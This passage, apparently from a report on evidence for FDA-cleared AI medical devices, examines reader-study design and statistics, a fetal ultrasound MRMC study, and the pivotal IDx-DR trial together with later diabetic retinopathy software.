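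Larger surveys rely mainly on the FDA's public summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Just over half of the summaries described a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. The median sample size, where given, was 300. Only 127 summaries gave the number of study sites. The 98 summaries that Youssef and colleagues examined gave similarly little detail about the reference standard. Of these, 56 did not explain how the makers had established the right answer, 27 referred to experts without giving their qualifications, and seven mentioned biopsy.

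A survey of 903 devices by the cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues found that clinical performance studies were available for 505 (56%), according to RAPS (2025). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on how people talk about AI, cites the same survey as finding that 24% had no such study. The record is unclear for the remaining fifth or so, whose makers may have done studies without describing them.

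Lunde found that three of 1,357 devices had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients. The researchers searched the medical literature for each device's name alongside terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", collected the trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries, and then looked for publications from those trials. Of the 34 trials they found, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect endpoint, and 25 had 500 patients or fewer. Radiology had registered trials for three of its 1,059 devices, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine.

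The true number is probably somewhat higher than three. A trial that began after clearance would not appear in the FDA's summary, and the literature search would find it only if the publication used the name and terms searched for. According to the paper, the predicate system lets gaps in evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next. That is plausible, but the data cannot establish it, because the study did not compare AI devices with other devices or analyse the trials by route to market. It also did not separate assistive from autonomous devices.

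### Thin summaries and thin testing

In a 2025 preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argued that such surveys often confuse rigour with transparency. Rigour is the quality of a maker's testing, and transparency is how much of that testing the public can see. They warned that conclusions about poor rigour may sometimes reflect poor transparency instead. They drew partly on what they called unwritten rules, which they learned while developing several cleared AI devices.

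The journal version gives examples, according to Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. In the authors' experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites not used to train the software, and from patients who resemble the intended population. They also suspect that nearly all AI products that take measurements from images have been tested on clinical data, even when the summary does not mention it. Lotter added that later 510(k)s for modified devices tend to disclose less.

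The FDA's rules support much of this argument. They require only a "brief discussion" of the tests in a 510(k) summary. A maker can instead file a statement promising to send the safety and effectiveness information, minus trade secrets and patient identities, to anyone who asks. For CADe software, the detailed account of testing belongs on the label, which a survey of summaries does not cover. A summary that omits the number of sites is therefore weak evidence that the maker used only one.

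However, outsiders cannot check unwritten rules, and developers of cleared devices benefit if people believe the hidden evidence is good. A hospital choosing between two products also gains nothing from a rigorous study it cannot read.

The argument is much weaker against Lunde's finding. That search went beyond the FDA's summaries, and the special controls for imaging software do not require trials of patient outcomes. A maker with a trial showing fewer deaths or readmissions would have strong reason to publicise it. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the 1,357-device study's researchers accepting the narrower point, that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep".

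The two camps also agree on some remedies. Lunde's paper calls for public registration of trials, prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Diab and Lotter want mandatory reporting checklists for 510(k) summaries and an independent database of test results. They would also require prospective clinical studies for any device that interprets radiology images autonomously, but would let makers of assistive devices continue to use retrospective studies. This lower requirement for assistive devices makes sense only if a clinician's review can compensate for the weaker evidence.

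## Reader studies, which test the clinician and the software together

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the software, and researchers compare both sets of answers with the reference standard. Usually several clinicians each read many cases, a design called a multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) study. Testing an assistive device alone cannot show how many of its errors reach patients, because a clinician weighs the output first.

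The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the most detailed official account of the design. This nonbinding guidance, first issued in 2012, covers CADe software for radiology, but Petrick and colleagues also refer developers of other imaging aids to it.

### How a study runs

Suppose a maker wants to test software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, and has 15 radiologists and 300 cases. In a fully crossed study, every radiologist reads every case both with and without the software, which makes 9,000 readings. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it takes a lot of the radiologists' time. Some studies therefore split the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own cases.

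The readings without the software form the control arm. The FDA generally considers unaided reading the most relevant comparison, but accepts others. If the software is meant to act as a second reader, the maker can compare it with double reading by two clinicians, which is a harder standard to beat than a single clinician. A maker can also compare its product directly with the predicate device.

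The order of reading should match the way clinicians will use the product. For software that clinicians consult only after forming their own opinion, the guidance describes a sequential design. The radiologist records an unaided answer, then sees the software's marks and may revise it. This takes only one session, and the two answers are closely comparable because they come from the same look at the same image. But the radiologist has spent more time on the case by the second answer, which could improve it whatever the software shows. A radiologist who knows that help is coming may also be less thorough at first, or hold back a doubtful finding, which would make the software look more useful than it is. To counter this, the FDA suggests randomly choosing some cases to be read without the software, and telling the radiologist which ones only after the first answer is recorded.

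Other software shows its marks from the start, so the aided reading, called a concurrent reading, needs a separate session. In the cross-over design, each radiologist reads half the cases unaided and half aided in the first session, then swaps the halves in the second. If everyone is tired or out of practice in one session, this affects aided and unaided readings equally and cancels out. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. The design adds random variation, because the same radiologist may judge the same image differently a month later.

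Software can help or hinder readers depending on how they use it. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance in Detecting Thoracic* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 reader studies of chest imaging, about half of them concurrent and half sequential. One study, by Beyer and colleagues, tried both arrangements for finding lung nodules. Sensitivity was about 57% without the software, 62% under one arrangement and 53% under the other.

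To guard against bias, the maker should also randomise the order of cases and the assignment of readers, and train the readers on cases that are not in the test. The experts who set the reference standard should not serve as readers. The maker must decide in advance how to score answers, such as whether a radiologist who circles a spot two centimetres from the tumour has found it, because a rule chosen after the results are in could favour the software.

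The guidance allows enrichment with diseased cases and encourages stress testing, in which the maker adds cases that are harder than usual but still within the device's intended use. For example, a study of polyp-detection software might add cases with small polyps. Stress testing can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with difficult cases. The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, because a maker could then fill the set with cancers that its product catches and radiologists tend to miss. It also discourages reusing test cases, because developers may end up tuning the software to them. A maker that reuses cases should limit how often it does so, recruit new readers each time and show its developers only summary results.

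### What counts as an improvement

The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, usually the AUC, as the main endpoint, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. Readers therefore first make the decision they would make in the clinic, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give the ROC curve.

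An invented example shows why a study needs to report the AUC as well as sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that software raises radiologists' sensitivity on mammograms from 80% to 86% but lowers their specificity from 90% to 88%. They could have achieved some of this gain in sensitivity without the software by recalling more women. If their ratings of healthy and diseased cases follow two bell curves of equal width, unaided radiologists who accepted a specificity of 88% would have a sensitivity of about 83%. Roughly half of the six-point gain therefore comes from a lower threshold for recall, and the rest from distinguishing sick from healthy patients more accurately. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rises only from 0.933 to 0.945.

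What these changes in sensitivity and specificity mean in practice depends on how common the disease is.

| | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study: 100 people with cancer, 100 without | 6 | 2 |
| Screening: 5 people with cancer, 995 without | 0.3 | about 20 |

The software appears to find three extra cancers for every false alarm it adds in the reader study, but in the screening programme it adds about 66 false alarms for every extra cancer. A programme might still accept that trade-off, since a missed cancer can be fatal and most recalled women need only further tests, but it could not judge the trade-off from the study's raw counts. The calculation also assumes that radiologists have the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, which may not be true.

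An ordinary ROC curve also ignores location. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow in one breast, and overlooks the tumour in the other, gets credit for a correct answer. Variants of the curve require the reader to mark the right place. One of them, the free-response curve, plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images.

### Why readers matter as well as cases

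The main result of an MRMC study is usually the difference between the readers' average AUC with the software and their average AUC without it. The researchers calculate AUCs separately for each reader before averaging them. They then need to estimate how much the difference might have varied with different radiologists and patients.

The standard answer uses a model by the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain in full. It splits each measured AUC into five parts:

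AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- **AUCᵢⱼ** is the result for reader j in condition i, where the condition is either unaided or aided.
- **μ** is the overall average.
- **τᵢ** is the effect of the condition. The study exists to estimate the difference between the aided and unaided values of τ.
- **Rⱼ** is how far reader j is above or below the average reader.
- **(τR)ᵢⱼ** is how far reader j's response to the software departs from the average response. Some readers gain a lot and others nothing, and σ²ᴛʀ is the variance of this term.
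- **εᵢⱼ** is measurement error, with variance σ²ε. It arises because the study has only a sample of cases, and because readers are not perfectly consistent from one day to the next.

In many statistical models the errors are independent. Here they are not, because everyone reads the same cases, and a set with unusually faint tumours will lower everybody's score. The model therefore has three covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of errors move together. Cov₁ is for one reader in the two conditions, Cov₂ is for two readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ is for two readers in different conditions. With r readers, the variance of the difference in average AUC is

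(2 ÷ r) × [σ²ᴛʀ + σ²ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)].

The readers' general skill, R, drops out because each reader is compared only with himself or herself. Cov₁ has a minus sign for a similar reason. If a difficult set of cases lowers both a reader's aided and unaided scores, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared effect. This is the main statistical advantage of using the same readers and cases in both conditions.

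The last term limits how much extra readers can reduce the variance. Cov₂ exceeds Cov₃ when readers share more of their errors within a condition than across conditions, as might happen if the software misled all of them about the same scan. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), which only more cases can reduce. Adding readers is still the only way to average out differences in how they respond to the software.

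Hillis and Schartz illustrate the trade-off between readers and cases with data from an older study that compared two ways of displaying MRI scans. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 114 patients. Even if an unlimited number of radiologists had read those patients' scans, the difference in AUC would have had a standard error of about 0.014, or a margin of error of nearly 0.03 either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a similar new study would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

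These figures are for a study meant to draw a conclusion that holds for new readers and new cases. A researcher with five radiologists who treats the readers as fixed needs only 126 cases instead of 213, but the conclusion then applies only to those five people reading new cases. Treating the cases as fixed requires 166, and the conclusion then applies to new radiologists reading the same cases. A hospital that buys the software has its own radiologists and patients, so it needs the conclusion that requires 213 cases. Hillis and Schartz complain that papers too often don't state which kind of conclusion they are drawing.

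The formula cannot correct for poor sampling. It treats the readers and cases as random draws from larger populations, but makers recruit radiologists who are available and willing. If all of them trained at one teaching hospital, a narrow confidence interval is weak evidence of how readers at a rural clinic would perform.

### A study of fetal ultrasound

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonio Suspect, an FDA-cleared product that checks still images of a fetus for eight abnormal findings. These findings include misplaced great vessels at the heart and the absence of the corpus callosum, the band of tissue that joins the two halves of the brain. Several of the researchers work for Sonio, which makes the product.

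Thirteen American physicians took part: six obstetrician-gynaecologists, five specialists in maternal-fetal medicine and two radiologists. Their experience ranged from two years to more than 30. Each read the same 750 images with and without the software, at least 28 days apart, and rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. The images came from 287 examinations at 47 sites. An abnormal finding appeared in 250 of the images, with about 31 examples of each type. Three experts judged every image, and their majority view set the reference standard.

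| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.689 (0.65–0.73) | 0.909 (0.886–0.931) |
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Agreement between readers (1 = complete) | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Average time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

The AUC rose by 0.219 (confidence interval 0.185 to 0.253). Every physician's sensitivity improved, by 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity improved for ten physicians and fell by at most five points for the other three. A lower threshold cannot explain this result, because it would have raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, and on average both rose.

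The gain is unusually large. In the chest studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.80, and in the reader studies behind the FDA-authorised breast and fracture products in Yuba and Iwasaki's survey, the gains were 0.02 to 0.06. The gain was larger here partly because the unaided physicians did poorly, which left a lot of room for improvement. They saw isolated still images, whereas a physician in practice can usually look at the whole examination and at moving pictures. According to the paper, this made the task harder than it would be in most real situations. Some readers also did not spend most of their working time on fetal ultrasound.

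Another part of the gain may come from readers knowing which findings to look for. The researchers did not tell them which eight findings the software covered. In the unaided session, physicians had to think of an abnormality and report it, and the analysis counted anything unreported as absent. In the aided session, the screen listed the findings relevant to each view, with the software's verdict on each. The software therefore supplied a checklist as well as verdicts, and a printed checklist might have produced some of the gain. The FDA lists the user's knowledge of what the software looks for among the factors that can affect results. A third reading with the list but without the verdicts would have separated the two effects.

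It is also unclear how much the physicians contributed once they had the software. Its output disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, and the aided physicians had a sensitivity and specificity of about 88%, so they seem to have been roughly as accurate as the software alone. They followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and about three-quarters of those where it raised a false alarm. Morisset and colleagues interpret the remaining cases, in which physicians overruled a wrong output, as a sign of synergy between human and machine. But the physicians may also have overruled some correct outputs, and the similar overall accuracy suggests that these errors nearly offset the corrections. Reliance on the same output could also explain the jump in agreement between readers.

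The study is still acceptable by the FDA's standards. It was fully crossed, had a suitable gap between sessions, used an analysis that allows for variation in both readers and cases, and drew its images from many sites. A smaller concern is that the analysis used the image as its unit, although each examination supplied more than two images on average. If images of the same fetus tend to be easy or hard together, the confidence intervals should be somewhat wider than those published.

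### How reading in a laboratory differs from practice

Readers in a study could read differently than they do in practice, because they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers and they soon notice if half the cases are abnormal.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in real screening work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but could not tell which cases were planted, and cancer remained rare, at about 1% of what they read. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed only 12%. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27% against 20%, though that difference could have been due to chance. Seven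 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The experiment changed two things at once, since the laboratory session had more cancer cases and its readings did not affect patients' care. Evans and colleagues argue that prevalence is the more likely cause, because radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real. Expectations can also change readers' behaviour within a laboratory. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read the same 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that suggested different chances of disease. Those led to expect more disease raised more false alarms.

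An FDA study by Gallas, Chen and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects laboratory results. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* used mammograms of women with dense breasts from a large American trial of digital against film mammography. In five laboratory studies, each with 20 radiologists, the share of cancers varied from 11% to 46%, and the difficulty of the healthy cases also varied. Prevalence changed the AUC by no more than about 0.02, but it did affect the radiologists' decisions. For digital images in the sets that most resembled screening, sensitivity rose from 68% to 75% as cancers became more common, while specificity fell from 61% to 53%. In the original trial, where under 1% of the women had cancer, sensitivity was 57% and specificity 91%. Anyone who took the laboratory figures literally would have expected false alarms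 in about 40% of healthy women, rather than the actual 9%.

These results support the FDA's preference for the AUC, but the AUCs from laboratory studies did not always match the trial's. For women with dense breasts, digital mammography did much better than film in the trial (AUC 0.78 against 0.68), but film did slightly better in all five laboratory studies. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. The original processing software was no longer available, and nobody had calibrated the laboratory's monitors. Their explanation is reasonable, and it means the comparison is not a clean test of reader studies. It also shows that a statistically sound reader study can give a different result from a trial because of how the images looked on the screen.

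The evidence is mixed on whether radiologists perform better or worse overall in a laboratory than in the clinic. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine radiologists reread mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. The experiment by Evans and colleagues points the other way.

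Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that earlier comparisons of clinical and test readings were uneven, because clinicians sometimes had extra images or computer aids that the test left out. They gave ten Australian screen readers sets of 200 examinations that each reader had already reported, and tried to match the information available in the clinic. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the clinical and test answers was 0.72 or 0.73 when readers could see the patient's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they could not. These figures are close to the 0.77 that another group achieved when they read one set twice under identical conditions, so most of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the laboratory.

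Test readings in that study also tended to have higher sensitivity, although the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because of how the researchers built the sets. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity for those cancers at about 50%. A reader who normally finds more than half of such cancers would probably do better the second time, wherever the reading took place.

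A reader study of an assistive device reports the difference between aided and unaided reading, so these distortions matter less if they affect both equally, but they may not. In an enriched set, most of the software's positive results may be correct, and readers soon learn to take them seriously. In screening, nearly all of them can be false alarms, and a radiologist who has dismissed dozens may also dismiss a correct one. The study would then overstate the software's benefit.

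A laboratory study could understate the software's benefit as well as overstate it. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic. At those rates, software that caught half of the missed cancers would add six percentage points to sensitivity in the study and 15 in practice. Only studies in routine practice can show which of these effects is larger.

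### What the design can and cannot detect

One argument for reader studies is that they can be smaller than clinical trials. The trial of digital mammography enrolled 49,528 women to detect an AUC difference of 0.06, and Gallas and colleagues consider a study of that size too expensive for a single manufacturer. A reader study can use archived cancer cases with confirmed diagnoses and finish in months.

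A reader study also allows a comparison that ordinary practice cannot, because the same radiologist judges the same tumour with and without the software. Neither the patient's anatomy nor the radiologist's skill can then explain a difference between the two judgements, and nobody is harmed if the software is misleading. Petrick and colleagues explain that the controlled setting and enriched cases are meant to isolate the effect of the aid, not to measure clinicians' real-world performance. On this view, the change in AUC is the most trustworthy number in a reader study, and the levels of sensitivity and specificity are the least trustworthy.

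Reader studies do not suit some products, such as software that assists with colonoscopy. A colonoscopy cannot be repeated from an archive as an X-ray reading can, because the doctor steers the camera and decides where to look. Makers can test this software on patients instead, as in the randomised trial of GI Genius.

Rare failures are the hardest for a reader study to detect. If software fails badly on one scan in 1,000, a set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such scan. Adding readers does not help, because 15 radiologists reading the same 300 scans still cover only 300 scans. Uncommon forms of a disease are also easy to miss. A tumour type that makes up 2% of cancers will appear about twice among 100 cancer cases. If every radiologist overlooked both because of the software, sensitivity would fall by two points, well within the margin of error. The requirement to include enough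 cases from important subgroups helps detect weaknesses the maker has anticipated, but not a fault that appears only with a scanner released the following year.

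## The evidence required of a device that gives its own result

A reader study cannot test an autonomous device, because no clinician reads the images. The FDA authorised the first such device, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023).

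Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx-DR moves the check to the family doctor's clinic, where these patients already go.

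### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary-care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx, the device's maker, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the software, images and results until the data were final.

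Staff at each practice took the photographs after four hours of training, and none had photographed an eye before. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software reported within seconds whether the quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

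At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first set. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results, and the majority view became the reference standard. A patient counted as having more-than-mild disease if either eye had at least moderate retinopathy or macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

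This reference standard was demanding because the readers could see disease outside the software's pictures. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where experts judged the same images as the software. In the clinics, the software's sensitivity was 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the better reference images, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients.

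Partway through, the trial enriched its sample by recruiting people with high blood sugar. Of the people in the final analysis, 319 were recruited this way, and 32% of them had more-than-mild disease, compared with 19% of the rest.

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures. The reading centre did not complete grading for 40 of them, which left 852. The software could not get a good enough image from another 33, which left 819.

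| | More-than-mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). The paper's main figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also corrects specificity for the enrichment.

The 25 missed patients mostly had less dangerous disease. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose reference photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy or oedema. It did less well on oedema at the centre of the retina seen on OCT scans, finding 16 of 19 cases, but the expert readers, working from photographs alone, had recognised only six of those 19.

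### What passing the trial meant

Both the paper and the FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, compare the results with thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The trial did not prove a sensitivity above 85%, because the lower 95% confidence limit was 81.9%, so the results are compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%. For specificity, the lower limit was 86.9%, which is above the threshold.

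The paper's methods section lists the null hypotheses as a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the trial would succeed if it could reject both. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which Abràmoff and colleagues say were based on expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They nevertheless call these figures "superiority endpoints" and report that the software exceeded them, although for sensitivity only the point estimate, not the whole confidence interval, was above 85%.

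On a simple binomial calculation, the software would have ruled out a sensitivity of 75% by finding 161 of the 198 patients with disease (81%). To demonstrate a sensitivity above 85%, it would have had to find about 179 (90%). It found 173, which was enough for the first threshold but not the second. The paper's worst-case analysis confirms that the software only had to rule out 75% to pass. If the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade, its sensitivity falls to 80.7% with a lower limit of 76.7%, and the paper still counts this as a pass.

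So the trial showed with high confidence that the software misses fewer than one in four patients with more-than-mild disease, and its best estimate was about one in eight. The FDA had the full results and did not have to rely on the 75% figure. But a later maker that claims to have met "the same standard" could mean a best estimate of 87%, a threshold of 85% or a null hypothesis of 75%.

### Predictive values and unusable images

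At the trial's prevalence of 24%, the positive predictive value was 72.7% (173 of 238) and the negative predictive value was 95.7% (556 of 581). Prevalence is probably lower in routine use. It was 12% in the study behind a later product, AEYE-DS, and that study did not need enrichment. If 10% of patients have more-than-mild disease and accuracy is unchanged, the results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

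| | Trial (24% prevalence) | Routine use (10% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease flagged | 211 | 87 |
| Patients with disease missed | 31 | 13 |
| False positives | 79 | 94 |
| Positive predictive value | 72.7% | 48% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.7% | 98.5% |

About half of the patients sent to an eye specialist would then have mild disease or none. That is tolerable if specialists have the capacity to see them, because people with diabetes are supposed to have a yearly eye examination anyway.

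All of these figures leave out the 33 people for whom the software gave no result. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, ten of them had more-than-mild disease. The effect of including the 33 depends on what happens to a patient without a result.

| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as wrong results | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
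| Counted as referrals | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

The last row matches the device's label, which warns that a patient whose eyes cannot be photographed even with drops may have sight-threatening disease and should see an eye specialist. If clinics follow this advice, excluding these patients slightly understates sensitivity and overstates specificity. The middle row is more accurate if clinics let them go home without a referral.

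The official record is inconsistent about the size of this group. The FDA's 2018 summary gives 33 people in one place and 38 in another. A later filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, implies 31, only five of whom had the disease, which would make the worst-case sensitivity 85.2%. These differences don't change the overall picture, but the evidence for the first autonomous diagnostic device should make clear how many sick patients it failed to assess.

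### The special controls beside those for CADe

When the FDA granted the De Novo request, it turned much of the trial's design into special controls for later retinal software. The table compares these controls with those for CADe software in the FDA's 2020 order.

| | Retinal diagnostic software | CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Main proof | Sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each result | Improved reader performance, with standalone performance also described |
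| Conditions of testing | "Anticipated conditions of use" | Use according to the instructions, in the intended patients; archived images are acceptable |
| Variation between operators and cameras | Clinical data must measure both | Enough cases from each type of imaging equipment; nothing on operators |
| Human factors | Testing of how training affects users' performance | No requirement |
| Training | The maker must provide a programme | The label must describe it |
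| Later changes to the software | A protocol for identifying changes that could affect safety or effectiveness | No requirement |
| Labelling | Effect of image quality and user training on results; warnings to use it only for the stated disease and to advise follow-up | Reading protocol, intended users, situations where it may fail, results by lesion type, disease stage and equipment |
| Comparison with clinicians | No requirement | Clinicians with the software against clinicians without it |
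| Patient outcomes | No requirement | No requirement |

The requirements on operators and cameras exist because a bad photograph can produce a wrong result that nobody questions. IDx met them with a separate study in which three operators using two cameras took 24 people through the whole process ten times each. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them, and its answer changed once for the other. In the human factors test, novices got usable pictures from 96% of patients, against a target of at least 80%.

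The retinal controls set no minimum accuracy and do not require a prospective trial. Their phrase "anticipated conditions of use" strongly suggests such a trial, but the FDA has some freedom in how it applies the phrase.

### The successors

By August 2026 the FDA had authorised eight versions of such software from four companies, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. All but the first went through the 510(k) pathway. The table gives the main results for five of the eight.

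| Device | FDA decision | Analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | 819 people | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% |
| EyeArt, largest primary-care group | August 2020 | 335 people, by eye | 92.9% (92 of 99 eyes) | 85.6% |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | June 2022 | 809 people from the 2017 trial | 87.7% (171 of 195) | 90.1% |
| AEYE-DS, one image per eye | November 2022 | 462 people | 93.0% (53 of 57) | 91.4% |
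| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | 871 people | 85.6% (184 of 215) | 91.8% |

EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk, began its trial before there was a predicate and planned a De Novo request. Once IDx-DR became one, the company could use 510(k) instead. According to the clearance summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, Eyenuk analysed 655 of 915 eligible participants, excluding people under 22, patients at specialist retina clinics, those with a recorded history of retinopathy and those who did not complete the study. These exclusions made the group more like the intended patients but left some subgroups very small. Among people recruited in sequence at primary-care sites, the software found disease in all 11 affected eyes, a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval that starts at 74%.

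In the larger primary-care group in the table, counting eyes with no usable image as failures lowers EyeArt's sensitivity from 92.9% to 88.5% (92 of 104). Its results also varied more with the operator. When three people photographed the same eyes, the results for more-than-mild disease agreed for 90% of eyes. A patient's result could therefore depend on who took the photograph, and no clinician would be checking the image to notice.

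AEYE-DS had a stricter statistical test than IDx-DR. According to the summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the lower confidence limits had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. IDx-DR's lower limits were 81.9% and 86.9%, so it would have narrowly failed on both measures. The thresholds are so close to these figures that AEYE Health presumably took them from the results of IDx-DR, its predicate, in which case the comparison made the test stricter.

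But AEYE Health also tested a version of the process with two images per eye, for which the lower limit for specificity was 85.2%, short of the goal. The company argued that a few more unnecessary referrals did no harm, since sensitivity was higher. The FDA cleared the device with instructions that allow either process. The argument is reasonable for this disease, but the clearance shows that a device can miss a goal set in advance and still be cleared.

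The company tested IDx-DR v2.3 on stored images from the 2017 trial instead of running a new clinical trial. It had replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. Sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7%, although the new version detected two fewer patients with the disease (171 instead of 173). The percentage went up because the software gave no result for more people (41 instead of 31). If every patient without a result sees a specialist, using the new version leads to one more diagnosis than using the old one, but if none does, it leads to two fewer.

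Stored images are a weak test of this change because, in 2017, staff retook photographs until they passed the old quality check. With the new check, staff would have retaken different ones, and the archive cannot show how those retakes would have turned out. The company tested the new interface on novice operators in a simulated setting, which covers part of the gap.

The newest device, iPredict-DR, had a new prospective trial, and its estimated sensitivity was below that of IDx-DR eight years earlier. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2026), the analysis treated people with ungradable reference images as diseased, so a negative result for them counted as a miss. This estimate is therefore somewhat pessimistic. Even so, its lower limit of 80.3% would not have met AEYE Health's goal. Each maker chooses its own hypothesis, and the special controls do not stop makers from lowering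 the target again.

### Accuracy outside the pivotal trials

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, two with a handheld camera. Sensitivity was 92% or 93% in each study, and specificity was between 89% and 94%. Most of the researchers work for AEYE Health, and they describe IDx-DR's sensitivity as below a "meaningful threshold of 90%". The trials can't firmly rank the two devices, because the first AEYE-DS study had only 57 patients with the disease and its confidence interval for sensitivity (83% to 97%) covers most of IDx-DR's (82% to 92%). The title's "over 1,200 patients" counts 317 people twice, because the second study re-examined participants from the first.

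A change of camera can affect a device's accuracy more than a change of software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a trial of LumineticsGo, a handheld version from IDx-DR's maker, at eight primary-care practices. LumineticsGo takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina than the desktop version. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues give its sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%, well below the desktop version's. LumineticsGo is not among the eight authorisations that Innolitics lists.

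Specificity also varies with patients' age. In the 2017 trial it was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas have a shiny inner surface that the software can mistake for signs of oedema. Two studies of IDx-DR in children and young people put its specificity at about 79%. The device's indications exclude anyone under 22, and these figures suggest that there is a practical reason for the limit.

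*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that Heydon and colleagues tested EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England and found a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needs referral. This is higher than the sensitivity in the primary-care group of Eyenuk's American trial, but the two studies had different patients and reference standards.

### Access and follow-up

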